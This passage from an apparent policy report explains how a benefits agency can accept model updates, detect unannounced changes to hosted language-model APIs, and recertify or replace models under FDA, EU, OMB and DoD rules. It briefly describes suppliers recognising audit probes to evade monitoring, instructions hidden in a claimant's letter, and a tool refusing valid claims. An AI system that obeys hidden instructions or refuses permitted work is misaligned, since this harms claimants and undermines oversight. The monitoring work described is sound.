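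The benefits agency could follow the same order. It would first run the new model with the old prompt, which shows what an update would do if nobody adjusted anything. Its developers could then retune the prompt on cases outside the acceptance suite, such as the 50 the agency gave to bidders. Finally, the agency would use the private cases to compare the new model with its new prompt against the old model with its old one.

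### Accept, accept with limits, or refuse

The agency should write its decision rule before the first run. The rule below combines the 2-point margin with a separate limit for critical cases. If the update causes no new failures in 149 critical cases, the agency has evidence at 95% confidence that it breaks fewer than 2% of such cases.

| Decision | Conditions | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The lower bound is above −2 points; at least 149 critical cases show no new failure that recurs in reruns; the new version still meets the original pass mark | The new version drafts every letter |
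| Accept with limits | The whole suite meets the margin and the pass mark, but the critical cases show new failures or are too few, and software can separate the risky letters | The new version drafts the other letters; the risky ones get the old version or an extra check |
| Refuse | The lower bound is below −2 points, the new version misses the pass mark, or the agency can't separate the risky letters | The agency keeps the old version, and the supplier may offer a corrected one for testing on fresh cases |

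The original pass mark is needed because small losses add up. If each of five updates lowers the score by just under 2 points, every one could pass the comparison with the version before it, yet the tool would end up nearly 10 points worse than the one the agency bought.

In the worked example, the new version meets the 2-point margin, but it was tested on only 60 critical cases and had six new failures among them. Assuming it also meets the pass mark, the agency should accept it with limits. The limit has to depend on something software can detect before the letter goes out, such as whether the draft is a refusal. An instruction to "use the old version for valid claims with untidy evidence" wouldn't work, because nobody knows in advance which claims are valid. The agency could let the new version draft award letters and send every refusal to a second caseworker, who decides the claim without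 seeing the draft. Sheng and Lu tested a related idea, sending risky cases back to the old model, which would also work here as long as the supplier keeps that model running. The extra check can end when the agency has collected another 89 critical cases, corrected the prompt, and found no recurring new failure in the full 149.

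## Detecting changes that nobody announced

When a supplier changes something but keeps the same model name, the agency has only the model's current answers and the records it saved at acceptance. It can't run a paired comparison without access to both versions, and it has no reason to run one if it doesn't know about the change.

Suppliers publish little that would help a buyer detect an unannounced change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model companies on what they disclose after release. All nine offered versioned model names, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety documents. None disclosed in its API responses how it had routed a request.

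### Scoring a few cases every day

The simplest method is to send test cases every day and score the answers. Checking whether the text is identical to last month's doesn't work, because a hosted model's wording varies even when the model hasn't changed.

The benefits agency could draw 20 of its 500 cases at random each morning and have software check the decision, amount and appeal deadline in each. The accepted tool gets about 475 of the 500 right, so it should fail one case a day on average. An unchanged tool would still fail three or more cases on about one day in 13, so the agency has to look at results from many days rather than just one.

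It should also log the model name returned, the length of each answer and the number of refusals. These records cost nothing extra and can immediately reveal a large change, such as when GPT-4's answers suddenly became shorter in 2023.

### Comparing two samples of text

A more sensitive method compares the whole spread of answers, whether or not they are right. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects several answers to each prompt from both a reference and the service being checked. The reference can be the original weights, if the developer has published them, or the same service at an earlier date, so the agency could use answers it saved in December.

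Their measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

> MMD = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are two December answers to the same prompt, b and b′ are two of today's answers, and k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two December answers match in 14 positions on average and two of today's match in 16, but a December answer matches one of today's in only 11. The MMD is 14 + 16 − 2 × 11 = 8. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

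To find out whether 8 is unusually large, the agency mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD. It does this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the random splits give 8 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, with about ten answers to each and at most 50 tokens per answer. They tried it on models they had quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight, which makes them cheaper to run) or watermarked with a hidden statistical pattern. The test's median power (its chance of catching a real change) was 77.4%. In summer 2024 they checked 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

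The companies behind those 11 endpoints may not have been cheating, since implementing a sampling setting incorrectly also changes the answers. But only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that would alter the answers, so most customers had no reason to expect a difference.

### Mild and partial changes

Text comparison works much less well when the change is mild or affects only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried the MMD test on models quantized to eight bits. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when the quantized version wrote every answer. For larger ones, power fell to about 5% when the quantized version wrote a fifth of the answers. That is no better than chance, because a test at the 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues' figure is probably higher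 because they tested a wider range of changes, including watermarks and coarser four-bit models.

Other text-based checks did no better in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Classifiers trained to distinguish quantized models from the originals were right about half the time, no better than chance. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test before quantization and 77.8% after. Asking a model its name revealed at most its family, and a system prompt could make it give a false name.

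Unannounced changes are harder to detect because honest suppliers also differ in their sampling settings and default prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate such differences. With 200 requests to a service that secretly sent 10% of them to another model, the MMD test then had no power to detect the substitution. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also had none, although its developers had designed it to resist suppliers that try to evade audits.

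*API-TAIL* instead proposes running the claimed model locally and measuring how unlikely that model would be to write each returned answer. A changed setting makes the whole batch more or less likely, so the method adjusts for that before counting the individual answers that still look too unlikely. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, but in one set-up it never did. The method suits an agency that rents an open-weight model from a cloud host, but it doesn't work for a closed model like GPT-5, which an agency can't run locally.

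### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities the model gave to its top few tokens, usually as logarithms called logprobs. A slight change in the weights can shift these numbers long before it changes a word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the logprobs. Because the numbers vary a little from request to request, they average each token's logprob over several requests and compare the averages from two periods:

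> S = average over tokens of |mean logprob before − mean logprob after|

Shuffling the requests between the two periods shows how large S could be by chance, as with the MMD test. On small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of further training. The changed model had a higher reading than the unchanged one in 91.5% of comparisons, against 67.0% for the MMD test. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the MMD test.

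Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, so the cause stays unknown without the supplier's help.

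The main limit of monitoring with logprobs is that many endpoints do not return them. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers reached through OpenRouter did. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI offered logprobs in March 2025 and Anthropic did not. A buyer who wants this monitoring should require logprobs in the solicitation, because a supplier has little reason to add them later for one customer.

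### Cheaper tests that need only text

Several methods from 2026 get much of this sensitivity from one-word answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, the service sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time.

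To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. For each check, they send five of these prompts three times each. If each prompt had two equally likely answers, all three answers to one prompt would agree by chance 25% of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

Daily checks on 53 endpoints over 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them: the host Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a newer model. The checks covered only cheap endpoints. The method also requires a temperature near zero and a visible first token, so it would be hard to use on Claude Opus 4.7, which no longer accepts a temperature setting, or on a service that hides the model's reasoning.

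Language models are also bad at choosing at random, and the answers they give most often differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identifies models by asking everyday questions such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". With about 120 one-word answers, the method rejected the right model 10.6% of the time and accepted a wrong one equally often. An agency that ran it daily at that setting would get about 39 false alarms a year.

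In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check a model's identity by asking it five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per check. For the four models they examined most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time when another model had completely replaced the claimed one. But for some models, harmless changes such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature also set off the test.

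| Method | New requests per check | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored cases | 20 | Known correct answers | Slow to notice small declines |
| MMD | About 250 | A saved sample of answers | Misses mild and partial changes |
| Logprobs | About 10 | Probabilities from the supplier | Most endpoints don't return them |
| Border inputs | 15 | Temperature near zero | Fails if reasoning is hidden |
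| Multiple-choice questions | 250 | A trusted reference | Reacts to harmless settings |

### How many false alarms to expect

If the agency tests an unchanged model every day at the 5% significance level, it can expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). At the 0.1% level, it can expect 0.365 a year, or about one every three years. If it tests ten kinds of claim separately at that stricter level, the total rises to nearly four a year.

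Whether staff should believe an alarm also depends on how often real changes happen. In the logprob study, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, even if the test caught every real change, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be genuine at the 5% level. At the 0.1% level, about 70% would be genuine. The agency's own model could change much less often, since most of the changes in the study were in open-weight models.

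A confirmation test can cut false alarms with little extra testing. If the agency follows each alarm at the 5% level with a second test at the 1% level, using new answers, false alarms would fall to about 0.18 a year, or one every five and a half years. This works only if the tests are independent. They won't be if both use the same December sample, because a sample that was unusual by chance would set off both. The agency should therefore save two separate baseline samples at acceptance, since it may be unable to collect another after the model has changed.

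Requiring a second test to confirm the first also means missing some real changes. If each test catches a particular change 80% of the time, both will catch it on the first day only 64% of the time, but the chance rises to 95% within three days. The second test should run within an hour of the first, because a fault like the worst of Anthropic's misrouting may be gone by the next morning.

Many monitoring systems recalculate a rolling average after every new result and raise an alarm whenever a change looks statistically significant. Li tried this at the 5% level on data in which nothing had changed, and 75% of the runs produced a false alarm. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm.

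Sequential methods are designed for data that is checked repeatedly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general form, in which an alarm goes off the first time a running measure of evidence passes a limit b. A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes.

One such measure works like a bet. The agency starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the tool's failure rate has doubled from 5% to 10%. It multiplies its money by 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2 for each failed case and by 0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947 for each pass. If the rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however often the agency checks. If the rate has doubled, the tool fails about two of the 20 daily cases, so the money grows by about 51% a day and passes $1,000 on the 17th day. If half the cases start to fail, the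 money passes $1,000 on the second day.

When nothing is wrong, the money shrinks to almost nothing, which would delay a later alarm. The agency can limit this delay by starting a new $1 bet every Monday and keeping the old ones running. A year's 52 bets then have at most a 5.2% chance of producing any false alarm. The guarantee also depends on the 5% failure rate being accurate, so the agency should use the highest rate it measured in its repeated baseline runs.

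*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) combines a sequential method with text comparison, using 800 short requests per check. In trials with hourly checks, the method detected a new model version, quantization and new serving software at the next check. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

### Changed or worse

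Most of these methods detect a change in the distribution of answers, which does not necessarily mean that the service has become worse. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found that differences in the MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed between services. A new version that writes "we have decided" instead of "the agency has decided" could set off the MMD test without harming anyone.

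A service can also get worse without setting off a probe. A model that starts misreading long medical files may still pick the same random numbers most often. An overall score can miss a decline too. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, while a monitor that tracked topics separately did. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model whose name had not changed. One component of a bias halved while a related one held steady. The model had also gone from reasoning before 59% of its answers in June to reasoning before all of them.

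The agency can use small probes to decide when to run the full 500-case test. After a confirmed alarm, it runs the test and compares the results with the baseline by type of claim. If the scores hold, it records the date and asks the supplier what changed. If they fall, caseworkers start checking every draft. If the scores fall without an alarm from the probes, the agency should first check its own guidance, rates table and mix of claims. It should still run the full test every week, because no probe covers everything the tool does.

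### Faults and substitutions that probes miss

A probe can only detect faults that affect the account that sends it. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 repeatedly affected the same customers. If such a fault reaches 30% of accounts, a single test account has a 70% chance of being unaffected. With ten accounts, the chance that all are unaffected falls to about 3%, provided the supplier assigns them independently. The agency should spread its probes across caseworkers' real accounts, regions and working hours.

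A supplier that wants to cheat can recognise a probe and send it to the model it agreed to provide. The letter "x" sent every hour is easy to spot, and so are questions from a published benchmark. Bruckner suggests rewording everyday questions for each audit. The agency's closed claims are better probes because they look like ordinary work. A probe can also miss a change when nobody is cheating, if the service stores its answer to a repeated prompt and returns it after the model has changed.

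Passing a test is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the MMD test on companies that resell access to commercial models, warns against treating a pass as proof of honest service. Stronger proof requires the supplier's cooperation. Cai and colleagues describe secure hardware that can certify which weights and software are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. A defence buyer could reasonably ask for such hardware.

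The agency's contract should also expressly allow automated probes from several accounts. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking or might discourage it.

### Evidence for a claim

A supplier faced with a claim will probably argue that the result was due to chance, that the agency changed something itself, or that the answers are different but no worse. The agency needs records to rebut each argument, and it has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong.

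Suppose the daily test raises an alarm on 3 March, and a second test that morning confirms it. The next day the tool gets 458 of the 500 cases right, below the contract's limit of 465 and well below the 472 to 478 of the baseline runs. The agency's file should then contain:

- the alarm rule, with proof that the agency fixed it before 3 March
- every check since acceptance, including those that found nothing
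- the raw answers, with times, accounts, regions, settings and the model names returned
- hashes showing that the agency's prompt, guidance, rates table and test cases had not changed
- the failed cases, and the letters sent since the last good result

Without the full history, a supplier could suspect the agency of running 20 tests and reporting only the worst result. The last good result also limits how far back caseworkers must recheck letters. If the tool passed all its checks on 2 March, they can start with letters from that date, although a slow decline may have begun earlier.

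If an integrator's product gets worse, the agency can narrow down the cause by sending the same cases directly to the underlying model, with the same prompt and documents. If the model's direct results have not worsened, the fault is probably in the integrator's software or settings. If they have, the model company is the more likely source. Neither result proves who changed what, so the agency should base its claim on the score limit, which applies whatever the cause.

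Suppliers can settle the question when they choose to. In December 2025, after Leshin and colleagues' system detected a change at the model host Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers because a machine had failed. Since other hosts have refused such requests, the contract should require an answer:

> If two tests on separate samples show a change under the agreed alarm rule, the supplier states within five working days whether it or a company it depends on changed the model, settings, filters, routing, serving software or hardware during the period, and gives the dates of any change. If it found none, it lists the records it checked.

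If an integrator can't get these details from the model company, it can still report what it asked and how the company replied. The agency keeps its rights under the score limit in the meantime.

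## Deciding when a change requires recertification

When the agency learns of a change, it has to decide whether its approval of the tool still holds. In December an official approved the tool for drafting letters, based on tests that may no longer describe it. The agency can't make this decision from the contract's definition of a material change, which only determines who gives notice and who pays for tests, whereas recertification concerns the agency's own responsibility to claimants.

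Repeating the full approval after every change would take a lot of staff time and discourage improvements. Suppose the agency's log shows 15 changes in a year, from new benefit rates to a new model. If each full retest takes 20 caseworker-days, the total is 300 days, more than one caseworker works in a year. In Europe, the paperwork and cost of reassessing an AI medical device after an update often lead manufacturers to sell models that never change, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

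Testing only what a change could affect is cheaper, and it works when staff can trace the effect. New benefit rates alter the amounts in letters, so the agency can check only those amounts. With a new model, nobody can reliably predict which cases will start to fail. Selective testing can also miss problems in unchanged parts, such as the sensors that supplied data to MCAS.

The agency could instead approve a range of changes in advance. It would write a plan setting out which changes it allows, what tests each must pass and what happens after a failure. A change that fits the plan would need no new approval. Medical device regulation has the most developed version of this idea.

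### Plans for changing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software for diagnosing and treating patients. A manufacturer normally must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress created an exception, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer needs no new application if the change follows a "predetermined change control plan" that FDA authorised with the device.

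FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain. FDA reissued this non-binding guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general.

The first part of a plan, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. FDA recommends "only a limited number" of changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might retrain the model on more data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or show that the device works for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The description also states whether software will install the changes automatically and whether every hospital will get the same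 version.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The manufacturer keeps its test data separate from its training data and sets the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version to catch small losses in performance that add up over several updates. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change.

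FDA allows a retest if the manufacturer traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when the cause is something like a corrupted data file. But a supplier that wants to pass will often find an outside cause, so an agency that copies the exception should require new test cases for the retest.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and their combined effect. For the benefits tool, this would include checking whether a new model and a new program for reading certificates could produce wrong dates together even if neither would alone.

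The plan has legal force once FDA authorises it. If a manufacturer departs from it, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan usually requires a new application. A competitor that seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one must by law use the version FDA reviewed, without the changes made under the plan.

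### How manufacturers have used the plans

Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher rate for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%), with more than half of the plans in radiology.

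These counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, 2023 and 2025 together would account for only 15 of the 43 plans. The second study may have covered only some of the year's devices, since 794 devices over three years averages about 265 a year. In either count, more than four in five devices had no plan. Both studies count plans that FDA authorised, and manufacturers may have used far fewer to make a change.

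Dabek and colleagues could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. One likely reason is that a plan saves an application but not much testing. *AEGIS* notes that manufacturers still have to validate every change within an authorised plan, and that they generally keep their models fixed after authorisation. A manufacturer that expects to update a device once in five years may find it easier to apply again when it does.

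The two best-documented examples allow more than routine retraining. Clarius OB AI measures a fetus on ultrasound images to estimate its age, weight and growth. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes a plan for the product that covers four changes, three of them meant to improve performance, including a new model architecture. FDA was therefore willing to let the manufacturer redesign the model's internals if the measurements still passed their tests.

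Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has been updated under its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and for clearing people who don't have it. The manufacturer tested it on data from patients who were not in the training set. Before releasing the new version, the manufacturer also had to show that it was non-inferior to the previous one in subgroups of patients. The benefits agency's rule for accepting a new model also combines an original pass mark with a comparison to the version in use.

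Users can't always tell what a plan allows. According to Eglovitch, 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, user notification and the impact assessment. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied at least partly on revised labelling or instructions, and only 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital that had to reread the instructions to learn about a new version could easily miss it.

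### When other rules reopen approval

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines the term, and Article 43(4) exempts changes that the supplier defined in its first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the supplier has to give. A supplier might write that it will "replace the language model periodically" and argue that this covers any successor, and a regulator might disagree.

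Suppliers have more time to work out which changes require recertification. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the Act's high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A European benefits office that buys a tool now would have to put its own recertification rule in the contract for the first year.

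US federal agencies already have a rule that covers the benefits tool. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims. A caseworker's signature doesn't by itself remove the tool from that category. Before using the tool, the agency must test it, complete an impact assessment, and have an uninvolved reviewer inside the agency examine the assessment. The assessment must include procedures for reassessing the tool after a "significant modification".

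OMB defines this as a change to the AI, or to how an agency uses it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation "misleading". This is the most practical test in these rules. After the agency adds carers' claims, an official reading the December results would wrongly assume they covered those claims. The definition also covers staff training, which becomes misleading if a new version makes different mistakes from the ones caseworkers have learned to check for.

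The agency applies this test to itself, however, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An official could easily make that argument when an old model is about to disappear and the backlog of claims is growing. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year. The agency must also publish a summary, which claimants' advocates can challenge.

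The main policy for weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Any change after a weapon's initial operational testing requires tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. If the change creates a new operating state, such as a new search mode, the Pentagon's operational test office can order tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again.

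Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". Looking for new operating states is also a poor way to find changes in a neural network, because a retrained model can pick out different objects while the weapon's operating states stay the same.

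The directive excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, which leaves out many likely military uses of AI. It wouldn't cover the mine-hunting drone or the cyber-defence tool, and it probably wouldn't cover a hosted model that suggests targets to staff but isn't part of a weapon. The navy could still copy a useful duty from it. The military service that owns a weapon has to watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more testing, even if the weapon itself is unchanged.

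The Pentagon may also have trouble applying the directive. Much of the retesting depends on orders from the operational test office, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office in 2025. DoD's AI office is responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons, and it now also has to meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. Hegseth's board for waiving requirements not set by law may be able to waive parts of the directive, because the directive is department policy.

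Security approval is separate. Federal agencies need an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official accepts a system's security risks, and OMB keeps that requirement for AI. Officials review the authorisation when a change could affect security, whether or not it affects the quality of the letters. For example, letting the tool read the agency's payments database might not change the drafts, but an attacker who hides instructions in a claimant's letter could steal much more. The agency's plan therefore has to cover both kinds of approval.

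### A change plan for the benefits tool

The agency can borrow FDA's three parts, but it is in a weaker position than a device manufacturer, which plans its own changes. It can't list what its model company will do next year. It can list the kinds of change that might reach the tool and decide how to treat each one:

> These changes need only a record, provided the next weekly test stays within the contract's limits:
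>
> - new benefit rates and minor corrections to guidance
> - new hardware or serving software
> - any tighter limit on what the tool may do
>
> These changes need a passed regression test:
>
> - a new model or model version
> - a change to the system prompt, reasoning settings, routing or filters
> - substantially rewritten guidance, or a new program for reading scanned documents
>
> These changes reopen approval:
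>
> - a new type of claim, or files longer than any tested
> - any step that the tool takes without a caseworker's signature
> - access to new data or systems
> - the loss of a safeguard on which the approval relied
> - a change already in use that fails its test and that the supplier can't reverse
> - a change to this plan, or any change not listed in it

If 10 of the year's 15 changes needed only a record, four needed a regression test and one reopened approval, the regression tests would take 80 caseworker-days. The reopened approval would add to that, but the total would still be far less than 300 days. The agency would pay for only some of this work, because its contract makes the supplier pay for retests after the supplier's own changes.

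The new benefit rates in April can make the weekly test misleading. The correct answers for the 500 closed claims use the old rates, so a tool with the new table would seem to get almost every amount wrong. The agency should have software recalculate the correct amounts before April and ask a caseworker to check a few by hand.

Tighter limits need no approval because staff must be able to apply them quickly. If the tool starts refusing valid claims, a team leader should be able to stop it from issuing refusals at once. To remove that limit later, the team leader would need a passed test, or a new approval if the change gave the tool more freedom than it had in December.

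A change to the system prompt needs the regression test even if it is only one sentence long. A one-sentence change, a 100-word limit, made Anthropic's coding product worse. Filters are harder to plan for because the contract lets the supplier install them before giving notice, so the agency has to test a change that is already affecting letters. Until the tool passes, a second caseworker could check every refusal.

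A changed tool can need a new approval even if it passes every test. Suppose the December approval relied on software that forced the model to look up the benefit rate before each draft, and a new model doesn't support forced lookups. Even if the new model looks up the rate in all 600 test cases, it could still skip the lookup in later use, which the tool the official approved could not do. The reopened review might take only a day if the developers add a check that holds back any draft written without a lookup.

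The tool can stay in use while the agency reopens approval. If the agency wants to add carers' claims, the tool can continue with sickness claims while staff collect and score carers' cases. OMB exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from its minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them, so the agency could first try the tool on a few dozen carers' claims. Those claimants would still need correct decisions, and a caseworker should decide each claim before seeing the tool's draft.

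The supplier would usually gain from having a change treated as lightly as possible, so it should have no say in how the agency classifies changes. One of the agency's two AI specialists could classify changes and run the tests. The other could review the results with someone from the appeals team, as long as neither reviewer helped build the tool. The official who accepted the risk in December, or a successor, would sign any new approval.

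The agency also needs a way to notice the cumulative effect of changes, which is the purpose of the last part of FDA's impact assessment. Each autumn, before the planned upgrade, caseworkers could read 50 recent drafts alongside 50 from the original acceptance test. They could detect a fall in accuracy using the original pass mark, but only a reader is likely to notice that refusals have become curt or that the explanation of appeals has moved to the second page.

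### Replacing the whole model

The plan treats a new model like an edited prompt, which many regulators would object to. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised FDA plan doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement". *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* adds that such plans cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that manufacturers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee them. Retraining a scan reader on more scans is a small, bounded change, but replacing a general-purpose language model can alter every answer at once, in ways nobody at the agency could describe beforehand.

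The best reply is that an agency can approve tested behaviour in one use. The agency approved only a tool that uses GPT-5 to draft sickness-benefit letters, from files of a certain length, for a caseworker to sign. It knew almost nothing about how the first model worked internally either, and relied on how well the tool handled closed claims. If a successor does at least as well on private cases, the agency has the same kind of evidence for it. The plan for Clarius OB AI follows similar reasoning, since it allows a new architecture.

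Clarius OB AI is an easier case, though, because it outputs measurements that a specialist can check against the image. A letter can go wrong in ways that no test case anticipates. For example, a new model might promise a sympathetic claimant that the agency will look at the claim again next month, which no earlier version had done and no scoring rule forbids.

The old model also has a record of actual use that the new one lacks. Caseworkers have corrected and signed about 50,000 of its drafts over a year, while the new model has been run on a suite of 600 tests, which covers only what the agency thought to measure.

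The agency can reduce this gap by putting each new model on probation. Before release, two people could spend two days trying to make it fail, with hidden instructions, contradictory evidence and angry letters. For the first two weeks after release, caseworkers would record every correction they make. At about 1,000 letters a week, that gives about 2,000 drafts. If none contains a new kind of serious error, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that such errors affect fewer than about 0.15% of drafts, provided that caseworkers would notice them. If one does, the agency should reopen its approval of the model, even if the overall score has improved.

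With that addition, the reply is strong enough for the benefits tool, because the agency can check the most important parts of each letter, a caseworker signs it and the claimant can appeal. The reply is much weaker for a general chat assistant that staff use for any task they choose, because there is no single use to test. Approval of such an assistant has to rest mostly on limits, such as which data it can access and which decisions staff may not base on its answers. A new model wouldn't change those limits, but it could make staff trust the assistant more than they should.

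For a model that helps to select targets, the objection is stronger than the reply. An enemy will look for the new model's weaknesses, and a test suite built from past operations can't include attacks that nobody has tried yet. Under DoD's directive, a substantially different algorithm can take a weapon outside its approval even if its missions and targets stay the same. Military buyers should apply that rule to target-selection software that the directive doesn't cover. The navy should also reopen approval whenever it loads new weights into the mine-hunting drone, because a ship may sail through a channel that the drone has wrongly reported as clear.

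## Planning for a model's retirement or sudden loss

A change plan works only if the agency can test a new model before the old one is withdrawn. The supplier's retirement policy determines how long the agency has, but an integrator, a cloud company or a government can shorten that time.

### Notice periods and service lives

Many recent models have lasted 12 to 18 months. In the table, a model's life runs from its release, or the date in its name, until it stops responding to requests or is due to stop.

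| Service | Notice promised | Examples of service life | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1: 12 months; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 14 months | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: 16 months; GPT-4.1: 21 months | Requests fail, unless the customer has arranged dedicated capacity |
| Google's developer API | No fixed period | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17 months; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 56 days | Google often sends requests to another model |
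| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version comes out | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 12 months; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 16 months | Requests fail |
| Microsoft's commercial cloud | Date set at launch; reminder 60 days before | 18 months, by policy | Microsoft switches many customers to a replacement |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days | Varies by model | Requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement |

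A buyer should plan on the promised minimum, because past practice can change. Anthropic gave about six months' notice in the first half of 2025, but 60 to 62 days every time since December, according to the dates in its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI seems to have given less notice than its own minimum. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't look like previews or specialised models, and its listing includes no safety or compliance reason.

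Google's developer service is the hardest to plan around. Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it announced in its changelog that requests for the model were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. On 18 September, Google assured customers that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, dates the notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 November, and rerouting began on 1 December.

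Rerouting keeps a service running, but the benefits agency would then be sending letters drafted by a model it had never tested. An agency that wants a Gemini model would do better to buy it through Google Cloud, where Gemini 3.7 Flash was still supported in mid-November, according to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

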